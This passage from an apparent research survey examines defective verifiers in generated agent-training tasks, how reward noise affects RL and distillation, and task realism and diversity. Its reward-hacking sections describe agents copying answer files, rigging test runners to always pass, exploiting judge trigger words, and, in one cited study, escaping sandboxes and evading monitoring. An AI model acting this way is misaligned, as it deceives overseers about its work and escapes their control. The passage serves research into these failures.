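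For terminal tasks, the reference solution must earn full reward in five runs out of five, and a script that does nothing must earn zero in five out of five. The repetition catches some verifiers with unstable verdicts, but one that wrongly rejects the reference solution one time in ten still has a 59% chance of accepting it five times in a row. An agent then applies more than 15 further checks, including whether the instruction or the environment supports everything the verifier tests. Human experts review the agent's judgements, and the company revises the checks when the experts disagree. Finally, strong agents attempt the tasks, and one agent tries to earn the reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. The company removes every task on which that agent succeeds.

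For software-engineering tasks, two agents check the tests for opposite faults. One looks for tests that the specification doesn't justify and, where practical, writes a reasonable alternative program and runs it to see whether the tests reject it. The other lists the requirements before it sees the tests, then tries to write incomplete programs that pass. This is a good way to check grading because the agents turn suspected faults in the verifier into programs that somebody can run.

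Some of Reflection AI's repairs resemble those for *T1*. When the reference answer to a science question was 3.5 m/s, the language models grading answers were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. The company rewrote such questions to specify the units, the precision and any physical constants, so that correct reasoning would lead to a single answer.

The screening applies to purchased tasks too, because human work doesn't guarantee correct grading. *Veritas* reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A cleaned version kept 500 tasks, and a later audit found that 26 of them still accepted wrong fixes.

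### Why the rates can't be averaged

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that agents could pass 409 of 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks, or 22%, without doing the work. This figure and the other figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into one estimate of how often tasks are defective.

| Audit | Who checked | What counted as a defect | Number examined | Result |
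|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A language model | Low scores on eight dimensions, or a disqualifying fault | 15,000 tasks | 39% rejected, 22% borderline |
| Huang and colleagues, review | An agent that could only read files | Shortcuts, missing checks, unstated requirements and other mismatches | 1,102 build rounds | 58% rejected |
| Huang and colleagues, manual check | People | A wrong answer or an ambiguous format | 20 environments | 30% defective |
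| Zeng and colleagues | Three models told to try, then a model judge with human auditing | A pass without the work | 1,860 tasks | 22% defective |

If a task's verifier requires the entries of a file in an order that the instruction never mentions, Yang and colleagues' audit should reject the task for a hidden requirement. The manual check for *ProbeAgent* would count it as ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues' audit wouldn't count it, because the verifier is too strict rather than too easy to satisfy. The audits also took place at different stages. The 58% refers to drafts, some of which the builder later repaired, and the 30% refers to environments that had passed every filter.

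A single bug can also cause many defects. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the benchmarks' own verifiers were faulty. In 35 of those cases, the program that reads Terminal-Bench's test results counted skipped tests as passes. Fixing that program would remove most of the 45 defects, so the defect rate in one collection can be a poor guide to the rate in another that uses different grading code.

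Even an exact error rate for a verifier wouldn't tell a developer how many of its rewards are wrong, because that also depends on the solver. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of failed attempts and rejects a share $\beta$ of successful ones, and the solver really succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts. The share of accepted attempts that are actually failures is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-p)}{\alpha(1-p) + (1-\beta)p}$$

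If a verifier accepts 5% of failed attempts ($\alpha$) and rejects 10% of successful ones ($\beta$), about 5% of the attempts it accepts are failures when the solver succeeds half the time. That share rises to 51% when the solver succeeds only 5% of the time. A verifier that is adequate for easy tasks can therefore be too unreliable for hard ones.

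## What defective tasks do to the trained agent

The harm from a defective task depends on the defect. An unsolvable task mostly wastes computing time under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, but it can do more damage under other reward schemes. The website experiment described earlier penalized a small policy for every step, and training on impossible tasks also lowered the policy's success on working sites.

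A verifier that rejects correct work removes part of the training signal. If one rollout in eight succeeds and the verifier rejects it, the group looks like eight failures and the success goes unused. If two succeed and the verifier accepts only one, training makes the other correct solution less likely. Accepting wrong work is usually worse, because training then makes the wrong behaviour more likely, and the model may carry it over to other tasks.

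Faults can also combine. Suppose the October-flights task has lost its two flights, but a stray file in the sandbox still contains the answer, 135. No agent can do the task honestly, so only rollouts that copy or guess the answer earn a reward. The task now trains the agent to look for answer files, whereas without the stray file it would have wasted some computing time.

### Random errors shrink the RL signal

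Let $r^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts, and $r^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of successful attempts that it rejects. (These are the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the earlier formula.) A successful attempt then earns $1 - r^-$ on average, and a failed attempt earns $r^+$. The difference is

$$J = (1 - r^-) - r^+ = 1 - r^+ - r^-$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a failed attempt than a successful one.

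GRPO compares each rollout with the mean of its group, so a reward that every rollout receives cancels out and only the difference in reward between successes and failures matters. If the verifier accepts 10% of failures ($r^+$) and rejects 20% of successes ($r^-$), successes earn 0.8 on average and failures 0.1. The difference is 0.7, or 70% of what a perfect verifier would give. This reasoning assumes that the errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the attempt succeeded.

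Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a simplified learner. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the gap in advantage between successes and failures is $J/\sigma$. If $p$ is the learner's probability of giving a wrong answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then $p$ changes over time as

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

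As long as $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, and noise only slows the fall. At $J = 0$, training pushes $p$ neither up nor down, and when $J$ is negative, training makes the model fail more often. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise, and the direction changed at $J = 0$, as predicted.

However, real training runs stop after a fixed budget, so slower learning usually means a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, gives the final scores from this experiment. At $J = 0.3$, the model reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards.

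The formula also implies that noise reduces $J/\sigma$ more on hard tasks, because false positives increase $\sigma$. With the error rates above, $J/\sigma$ is 30% lower than under a perfect verifier if the model passes the task half the time, but 55% lower if it passes only 5% of the time.

### The same verifier in distillation

Distillation has no group mean to cancel out the false positives. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and succeeds in 50. With the same error rates, the verifier accepts 40 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. The student then imitates all 135 accepted trajectories, although only 40 of them, or about 30%, are correct. So a verifier with $J = 0.7$ produces distillation data that is mostly failures, even though it would still point RL in the right direction.

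A developer in this position would gain more from reducing false positives than from reducing false negatives. Halving the false-positive rate would raise the correct share to 46%, while removing every false negative would raise it only to 34%.

How much the wrong trajectories hurt depends on what is wrong with them. An attempt that fails at the last step still shows the student many sensible steps, while one that cheats teaches it to cheat. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a team distilled six models on trajectories, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later RL, two of the six began cheating within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed. Without the distillation, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stalled but didn't collapse. These samples are too small to show that distillation made cheating more common, but it may have made the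 cheating more severe.

### Two papers that seem to disagree

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they made a fresh random draw and, with probability $p$, reversed every result for the whole group of rollouts, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. They then tested the model on 90 other problems with correct grading.

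The clean baseline scored 0.890. Scores stayed within one percentage point of that up to $p = 20\%$ and were about two points lower at 30%, but they dropped substantially at 40% and above. The margins of error are wide, and the true drop at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

The arithmetic explains why the model could tolerate so much noise. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the expected advantage is

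$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At $p = 20\%$, 60% of the signal is left, and on average it still points the right way. (Here $r^+ = r^- = p$, so $1 - 2p$ is simply $J$.)

Earlier work had reported that a model could improve at mathematics even when every answer in its training data was wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked that data and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers that the same model had generated. Its accuracy on three sets of competition-style problems was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

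They also used a real dataset with accidental errors, where the task was to translate questions into database queries over several turns. They checked 600 training examples from a widely used collection by hand and corrected the 372 (62%) that needed it. Models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original set than on the corrected one.

At low noise rates, the papers report similar results. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues' model lost 0.6 points and Zhu and Kang's lost 1.5. At higher rates, the percentages are no longer comparable. When half of Zhu and Kang's answers were wrong, the other half of the problems still had perfect grading. Five algorithms designed to make training more robust ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training under those conditions. In Plesner and colleagues' scheme, 50% noise makes the verdicts random, so they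 carry no information about correctness.

Gupta and Joshi resolve the conflict by separating the two kinds of error. A random reversal changes from one encounter to the next, so its effects tend to average out, but a wrong answer key stays the same every time. Generated tasks are more like Zhu and Kang's data in this respect. If the key for the October-flights task mistakenly includes a November flight, it will reject the correct total in every pass.

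The effect of wrong answers also depends on their source. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong answers were mistakes that the learner itself tended to make, and it produced them so easily that its average reward was 149% higher than on correct answers. This is a concern when tasks come from a model similar to the learner, since both may misread a log or count a header line in the same way.

When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers, the model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training. An answer key that no rollout matches should do no harm beyond wasting computation. One possible explanation for the drop is that GRPO greatly amplifies chance matches. If one rollout in a group of 16 matches the key by chance, its advantage is about +3.9, more than twice that of a success in the earlier example with two passes in eight.

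Plesner and colleagues' results also give reasons for caution. When they reversed the results of individual rollouts instead of whole groups, 10% noise lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. They also tried language models as judges, whose errors aren't random. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. This looks like a model learning to earn the judge's rewards rather than solve the tasks, though each judge had only one run.

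### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They had small models solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check perfectly, and planted specific errors in the verifier. Without these errors, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi, who also report the other two percentages in the table.

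| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts at random, at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, until the model abandons the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Learning stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Learning stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

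Training stalls because the verifier stops distinguishing between rollouts. When it accepted near misses, for example, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then received a reward of 1, so the advantages vanished.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model learned a whole style of answer along with each word. "Certainly" fits at the start of an ordinary calculation, so the model could still do the arithmetic. To include "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Training rewarded these answers and penalized honest calculation.

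The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. The collapse happened even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. In another test, a verifier that accepted near misses asymmetrically around the right answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate only caused a stall. The outcome depended on how often the model produced the trigger at first and how much reward it gained by doing so. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

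Across 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi consistently find that errors a model can learn to trigger cause stalls or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. In one study that used a language model as judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. But a false positive does little damage if the model can't exploit it. In another study, leaky unit tests raised the reward during training by more than eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

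Occasional accurate grading only partly fixes the problem. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, training was delayed rather than stalled, but they needed one at every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

### How far this carries to long agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and single-turn code. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. There are reasons to expect agents to be more vulnerable to defective tasks, and other reasons to expect them to be less vulnerable.

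An agent has many more ways to find a trigger than a model doing sums, which can only vary its text. In a terminal, an agent can list files, read an answer key or replace a test program. Agents also fail more often on long tasks, so a larger share of their rewards comes from verifier errors. Suppose eight rollouts attempt a task with a true success rate of 5% and a verifier false-positive rate of 10%. In about 38% of such groups, no rollout succeeds but the verifier accepts at least one, so the update rewards only failures. Updates from unrelated failures push in different directions and largely cancel out, but they add up if the agents all read the same kind of leaked file.

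On the other hand, the word "python" worked on every sum, while a wrong total in the flights task affects only that task. A model that sees each of several thousand tasks a few times has little chance to learn the quirks of any one. The greater danger is probably a flaw that many amplified tasks inherit from one seed, because it can reward the same cheat in all of them.

### RIVER: training on fewer, better tasks

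Gupta and Joshi write that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet, but *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, August 2026) comes close. It describes RIVER, a training recipe that filters TMax, a collection of 14,399 generated terminal tasks.

GPT-5.4 read each task's instruction, verifier and environment files, without running them, and gave the task one of eight verdicts. It judged 35.8% of the tasks clean. The most common fault, in 40.4%, was a verifier that would accept work that didn't solve the task. In two other collections, 10.1% and 3.3% of the tasks were clean.

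Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 120 of the TMax tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had found defective, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had found clean. So the filter is fairly reliable when it flags a task as defective, but it probably leaves many defective tasks in the training set.

In some trajectories, flaws in the task let the agent earn reward without doing the intended work. One task required it to recover the text of a news ticker from a video. Its reconstruction was only 37% similar to the correct text, so it copied the answer from a file that the builder had left in the sandbox, and passed. Another task required it to imitate a program that compares software versions. The program was broken and reported success for every input, so the agent wrote a script that always reports success, which also passed.

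Other verifiers rejected correct work. In one task, the agent correctly computed the value of the given formula as 0.664799, but the verifier checked for 0.664815.

In the filter's second stage, GPT-5.4 attempts each remaining task twice, and the team drops the tasks it fails both times. This leaves about 3,500 tasks, or 24% of the original collection. The final set therefore differs from TMax in difficulty as well as quality, and some of the discarded tasks may have been sound but hard.

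RIVER also penalizes repetition. If an agent's command and its output both closely resemble those of an earlier turn, training subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of the later turn's tokens. This happens after GRPO has compared the rollouts, so the model can learn not to repeat itself even from a group in which every rollout fails.

The team started from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from 78,000 terminal trajectories. They compared RIVER with RL on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from TMax:

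| Benchmark | Before RL | Random 3,500 tasks | RIVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Lite | 11.3 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 13.7 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 18.5 | 20.3 | 23.0 |
| Average | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.4 |

Training on random tasks, most of them presumably defective, produced an average gain of 5.2 points, about three quarters of RIVER's 6.9. The 1.7-point difference is only suggestive, because the averages varied by about a point across the three runs of each kind. The control may also have lacked the repetition penalty, in which case the difference combines the effects of the filter and the penalty.

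In a separate ablation, adding the penalty reduced repetition and noticeably raised average performance compared with the outcome reward alone. Rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing made them check more often but didn't improve their performance, which suggests that checking accompanies success without causing it.

A second set of experiments, with four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, gives stronger evidence for filtering. Yao and colleagues trained the models on the filtered tasks and compared the results with those published for the full TMax collection. The gains from RL were on average 106% larger with the filtered tasks on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They call this comparison an ablation on environment quality, which implies that the filter was responsible, but elsewhere they credit the result to RIVER as a whole. They also changed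 some of the training infrastructure, so the tasks may not account for all of the difference.

Using less than 30% of the tasks may be less of a handicap than it sounds. In another experiment, training on only about 800 tasks, all involving debugging or system administration, raised the success rate on held-out tasks of all kinds from 32.3% to 49.2%. Training on all eight categories raised it to 53.9%. If 800 tasks can provide nearly four fifths of the gain, the other 11,000 tasks in TMax may have added little, whether or not they were defective.

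The damage also depends on the model's earlier training. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues trained two models on TermiGen, the collection with 10.1% clean tasks, and gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. The model with narrow earlier training improved on these tasks but got worse on outside benchmarks, mainly because it learned to stop early and claim success. The model with broader earlier training, given the same tasks and rewards, improved on the outside benchmarks too. Yao and colleagues think an agent that can do the tasks gains less from shortcuts.

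They argue that RL mainly changes an agent's general habits, such as when it explores, repeats itself or stops, and teaches it few new skills. The experiment with 800 tasks fits this, since the agents' habits also changed in categories outside their training. Bad habits might spread to other categories in the same way.

### Does rewarded cheating spread beyond the task?

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which a model learned to do this in production coding environments. According to the summary in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model also misbehaved in ways unrelated to coding rewards: it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.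 Preventing the hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that hacking was acceptable each reduced the problem.

The researchers had trained the model on documents describing the available hacks before the RL, so it is hard to tell how much of the wider misbehaviour came from the rewards. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced the work using models with downloadable weights and found that hacking emerged consistently but the wider effects did not.

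Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two such models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on varied coding environments that they had chosen or built to be hackable. Both models learned to cheat, sometimes in ways the researchers hadn't expected. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both also cheated more often in unfamiliar environments, especially coding ones. But their scores on tests for sabotage, deception and similar behaviour stayed near zero, apart from one problem that Kimi had before training.

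The pair tried to provoke wider effects by telling a model during training that cheating was evil, so that it had to disobey to earn rewards. The model cheated anyway and showed no other change. They concede that their training may have been too short or too weak, and note that Kimi was hard to train.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar result for imitation. After training on trajectories that contained reward hacking, GPT-4o still scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with toxic characters became more active.

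A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by Qi, Wright and colleagues, found much more serious behaviour. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key and tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, it never made such attacks. But when a test had no obvious grader, or no reward for misbehaving, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

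In both Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment and the later Anthropic one, the models became more willing to break rules for a score and behaved normally when there was no score to gain. The difference in severity may come from the size of the model or of the training run. Only the November 2025 study found broad misbehaviour, and the documents are one possible reason for it. Even the narrower effect is a problem for developers, because agents at work often have a visible goal or test to satisfy. It is also hard to detect, since Qi and colleagues report that ordinary alignment tests barely revealed it in their model.

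All of the RL studies concentrated hackable tasks on purpose. Anthropic deliberately trained on its 80 flawed environments, though the flaws themselves may have been accidental. An ordinary generated collection mixes flawed tasks with sound ones, and agents may leave many of the flaws unexploited, as with the leaky unit tests. Yao and colleagues show that agents find and use accidental flaws, but they measured success on terminal tasks, not behaviour elsewhere.

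Evidence from real incidents is also inconclusive. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and could not identify a single root cause. It suspects that better training environments explain why a related fault, biased reasoning, has become less common in its newer models. It has added a test in which the agent faces a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The agent passes if it stops and reports the problem, but an agent that has learned to get the reward by any route may attack something outside the exercise.

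## Realism and diversity: which work the tasks represent

A task can run, have a solution and have every attempt graded correctly, and still be something nobody would ask for. A task is realistic if somebody would want it done and the data it starts from resembles the data they would have. The OpenELIS tasks described earlier meet only the first condition, because their patients are invented. The Wireshark question about two addresses meets only the second.

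Diversity is a property of a whole collection of tasks, and the word has several meanings. Suppose an amplifier writes a hundred requests to approve a flight plan in Aerobridge. One comes from a wedding photographer, another from a farmer who wants a field surveyed, another from a police force. The wording and the domain (the industry or occupation) vary, but in every task the agent opens the record, chooses "Approved" and saves. The application, the skill and the structure of the environment and its grading stay the same, so an agent that can do one of these tasks can probably do them all.

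The same instruction can also pose different problems depending on the data. "Add up the October flights" is a very different problem when there are 200 flights on several pages in three time zones than when there are two on one screen.

*AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its code. It generates small text-based worlds in three layers: the rules, the information the agent receives, and a "skin" that describes everything in words or pictures. Two worlds with the same rules but different skins look different but work identically. In 8 of the 36 worlds, the description contradicts the rules, so that poison restores health and water reduces it, and an agent that relies on the wording will fail.

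### Choosing software by economic weight

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted Gym-Anything to cover the programs behind the most economic activity. They started with 894 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. For each occupation they multiplied employment by the average wage, then scaled the results so that all occupations together add up to US GDP. The scaling factors are the same for every occupation, so an occupation's share of GDP is simply its share of wages. They then divided each occupation's GDP among the programs its workers use:

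$$\mathrm{GDP}_{\text{software}} = \sum_{\text{occ}} \mathrm{GDP}_{\text{occ}} \times p_{\text{computer}} \times s_{\text{category}} \times s_{\text{software}}$$

Here $p_{\text{computer}}$ is the share of the occupation's work that involves computers, $s_{\text{category}}$ is the share of that computer work done in one category of software, such as spreadsheets, and $s_{\text{software}}$ is the program's share of its category. Suppose an occupation accounts for $100 billion, 60% of its work involves computers, 30% of that is in spreadsheets, and one program has 80% of spreadsheet use. The program then gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = $14.4 billion from this occupation.

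Occupational surveys supply the first share, but a language model with web search estimated the other two. Errors in those two estimates multiply, so if both are 50% too high, the program's figure is 2.25 times what it should be. The team says the method gives a reasonable ranking but not precise dollar values.

The catalogue had about 16,600 programs, many of which can't run in a sandbox. To qualify, a program had to be free, work without an online account, have a graphical interface and need only hardware that software can imitate. About 3,400 qualified. The most common obstacle to access was the need for an account that only an organization can issue, which ruled out 4,651 programs, including the hospital records system Epic.

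When an important program failed the filter, the team replaced it with the closest usable program in its category and gave the substitute the original's economic weight. The Bloomberg Terminal, for example, has a weight of $79.5 billion in the team's estimates but requires a paid licence. The team made about 429 such substitutions while selecting about 488 programs, so much of the list probably carries weights that belong to programs the agent never uses. The team acknowledges that nobody knows how well performance on a free substitute predicts performance on the commercial original.

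Economic weight also matters less in the final collection than the formula suggests. Of 500 planned places, only 100 went to the programs with the highest GDP overall. The rest went to particular sectors such as healthcare and engineering, to each of the 22 major US occupation groups in turn, and to niche programs and missing categories. The team built 200 of these environments, including 53 that were selected because of a bug in the code. Every program received 80 candidate tasks regardless of its economic weight, so GDP influenced which programs are in the collection but not how much of the training each accounts for.

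### Relevant to a job, or representative of it

To check coverage, Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model name the occupation whose regular work would include each task, then assign that occupation to one of the 22 groups. The tasks covered all 22 groups, while OSWorld covers three by the team's count.

Their own examples show that tasks from different occupation groups can involve much the same work. A task counted as food service has a sommelier import bookmarks into Chrome and sort them into folders. One counted as production has a prepress technician make Chrome download PDFs instead of opening them, and one counted as transportation has a ship's officer delete bookmarks for video sites from Chrome. All three are browser configuration. A single task can also appear under two groups, as when a commercial diver's edit to dive number 2 in a logbook is listed under both construction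 and transportation. Other examples are much closer to the job, such as finding every patient who takes a recalled heart drug and flagging their charts.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's relevance to a job from its representativeness, which also requires the scope, context and complexity of the real work. They examined 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and had a language model map a sample of the tasks to O*NET's job families and work activities. A benchmark's coverage is the share of these categories that at least one of its tasks falls into. Coverage has little to do with the number of tasks. For example, GDPval, with 220 tasks, covers 47.8% of the job families and 58.5% of the work activities, while WebShop, with 12,251 tasks, covers 8.7% and 12.2%.

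Coverage doesn't measure how tasks are distributed across branches, since one task is enough to cover a branch. Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital by the team's estimate but accounted for 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work, which is 70% digital, accounted for 0.3%.

Coverage also doesn't measure how much of a job each task contains. ColBench, a synthesized benchmark with about 20,000 tasks, covers 43.5% of the domains and 48.8% of the skills, nearly as much as GDPval. But each task involves few domains and skills, so Wang and colleagues use ColBench as their example of automatic synthesis that captures only simplified fragments of real work.

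They suspect that developers choose domains where instructions are easy to specify and results are easy to check. The same pressure affects the wording of individual tasks. Fair grading requires an instruction that specifies the units, file name and format, so the October-flights task gives an exact path for the report. A manager would more likely write "how much did SkyHigh fly in October?" and expect the agent to work out the rest. Making the grading fairer can therefore make the request less realistic.

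### How developers measure diversity

A filter on wording, like the one in Self-Instruct, would keep most of the hundred flight approvals. A filter on meaning would probably remove some, but it could treat two approvals with identical procedures as unrelated because one is for a wedding and the other is for a police operation.

The share of tasks in each category depends on how the categories are defined. The hundred requests look varied when sorted by industry but all fall into one category when sorted by activity. In *CalibForge*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted their own terminal tasks and several earlier collections into the same 16 categories. They also had one teacher model attempt each collection's tasks and trained the same 30-billion-parameter student on the successful trajectories. Before this training, the student scored 7.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

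| Task set | Largest category | Share of tasks | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETA-Env | System administration | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| CLI-Gym | Debugging | 67.0% | 22.9% |
| TerminalTraj | System administration | 49.9% | 24.7% |
| Endless Terminals | File operations | 40.6% | 18.7% |
| CalibForge | Software engineering | 25.5% | 31.8% |

CalibForge, the broadest set, did best, but the rest of the ranking doesn't follow breadth. Endless Terminals is less concentrated than SETA-Env and CLI-Gym and did worse than both. The sets also differ in size and difficulty, and CalibForge adjusts the difficulty of its tasks, so its lead may have little to do with breadth. A narrow set can also suit a student meant for one kind of work. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in existing code, the student trained on CLI-Gym's debugging tasks came second with 28.3%, behind CalibForge's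 29.4%.

Capability tags are finer labels for the tools, techniques and kinds of problem-solving in a task. CalibForge's 5,431 tasks have 3,885 distinct tags, with a median of five per task, and 51.6% of the tags occur only once. These figures can make the training seem more varied than it is, because rare tags make up little of it. If the mean is also about five, the tasks have roughly 27,000 tags in total, counting repeats, and the 2,000 or so that occur once account for about 7% of them. Tags also can't show whether a skill is central to a task or incidental.

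Meng and colleagues measure a task's structure by counting its parts. The median task has two initial files or other artifacts, two software dependencies and seven test functions. At the 90th percentile, the figures are eight, seven and fifteen. These counts would show that the hundred approvals are structurally identical, but they would not distinguish a task whose seven tests check a calculation from one whose seven tests check that seven files exist.

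Comparing solutions would be more direct, since the hundred approvals would have nearly identical solutions. *Beyond Quantity* (2026) offers some support for this in coding agents, arguing that a lack of variety in trajectories limits generalization more than a lack of quantity does. But Li and colleagues, whose survey found that few systems check fidelity, also consider the evaluation of diversity and complexity under-researched.

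### Does diversity help?

Aggarwal and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter student on subsets of the collection, varying either the number of programs (50, 100 or 200) or the share of each program's tasks (25%, 50% or 100%). Either way, each doubling of the data added about 3.5 points to the average score out of 100. So this result alone doesn't show that adding a new program helps more than adding tasks in an old one.

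The difference appears when the scores for familiar and unfamiliar programs are separate. With a quarter of the programs in training, the average score rose from 16.7 to 24.2 on those programs, but only from 12.3 to 14.1 on the others. The team compared such gains with those from training on all 200 programs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after training on the subset} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score after training on everything} - \text{score before training}}$$

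Recovery was 65% to 87% on programs in the subset and 22% to 27% on unseen ones. The student had all the training data for the programs in the subset but still fell short of 100% on them, so data from other programs must help somewhat. But most of what the student learned was specific to the program. This suggests that training on the free substitutes may transfer poorly to the originals, although a substitute should resemble the original more than an arbitrary unseen program does. The student was also very small, and the team thinks larger models may generalize better.

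In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) varied the kinds of diversity separately. Their generator, SynthAPI, writes imitation apps, such as shops and messaging services, that an agent operates through code. They controlled the number of apps $A$, the number of tasks per app $T$, the number of starting databases per task $S$, and the amount of data in each database $D$, most of which was distractors. They trained 849 models by distillation and tested them on new apps.

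The best mix depended on the number of tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks, eight apps worked best, perhaps because the student saw each set of tools often enough to learn it. From 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly best. One database per instruction was best for small sets of tasks, and four were best for the largest. In the largest set, repeating an instruction with new data was therefore more useful than writing a new instruction, even though a filter based on wording would treat the repeats as duplicates.

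For each model size they fitted a formula for the score, scaled to run from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (the best result observed):

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the number of apps, databases and distractors, and the second describes how closely the model approaches that ceiling as the number of tasks per app grows. The team left the largest training runs out of the fit, and the formula predicted them with an average error of 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. The formula simplifies by assuming that doubling the apps raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the databases.

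With the total fixed at 32,768 tasks, Szot and colleagues compared a mix of 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each against a more varied mix of 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and more distractors. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the varied mix raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 38.4% to 45.0%, but that of a 27-billion-parameter model only from 73.8% to 74.1%. On ASTRA-Bench, where tasks involve detailed personal context, the larger model scored 80.2% with no training and 79.3% after training on the varied mix. The researchers concede that their invented data lacks the depth of long email chains and documents. More variety may not make up for that lack of depth.

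*DIVE* (2026), whose generator runs real tools first and derives tasks from what they return, also reports that scaling diversity works better than scaling quantity. But *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, lists diminishing returns from simply adding different environments as a key challenge. In the AUTOENV experiments, a fixed method for improving an agent's prompts or code gained about 8 points on 6 worlds but only about 3 on all 36. Zhang and colleagues got better results when they chose a method for each world, so variety can also require a more flexible way of learning.

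### Coverage or better verifiers?

Yao and colleagues, who filtered the TMax collection for the RIVER experiment, argue that verifier quality matters more in RL than the number or diversity of environments. Training on only two of their eight task categories lowered performance somewhat, but training on four did not lower it overall.

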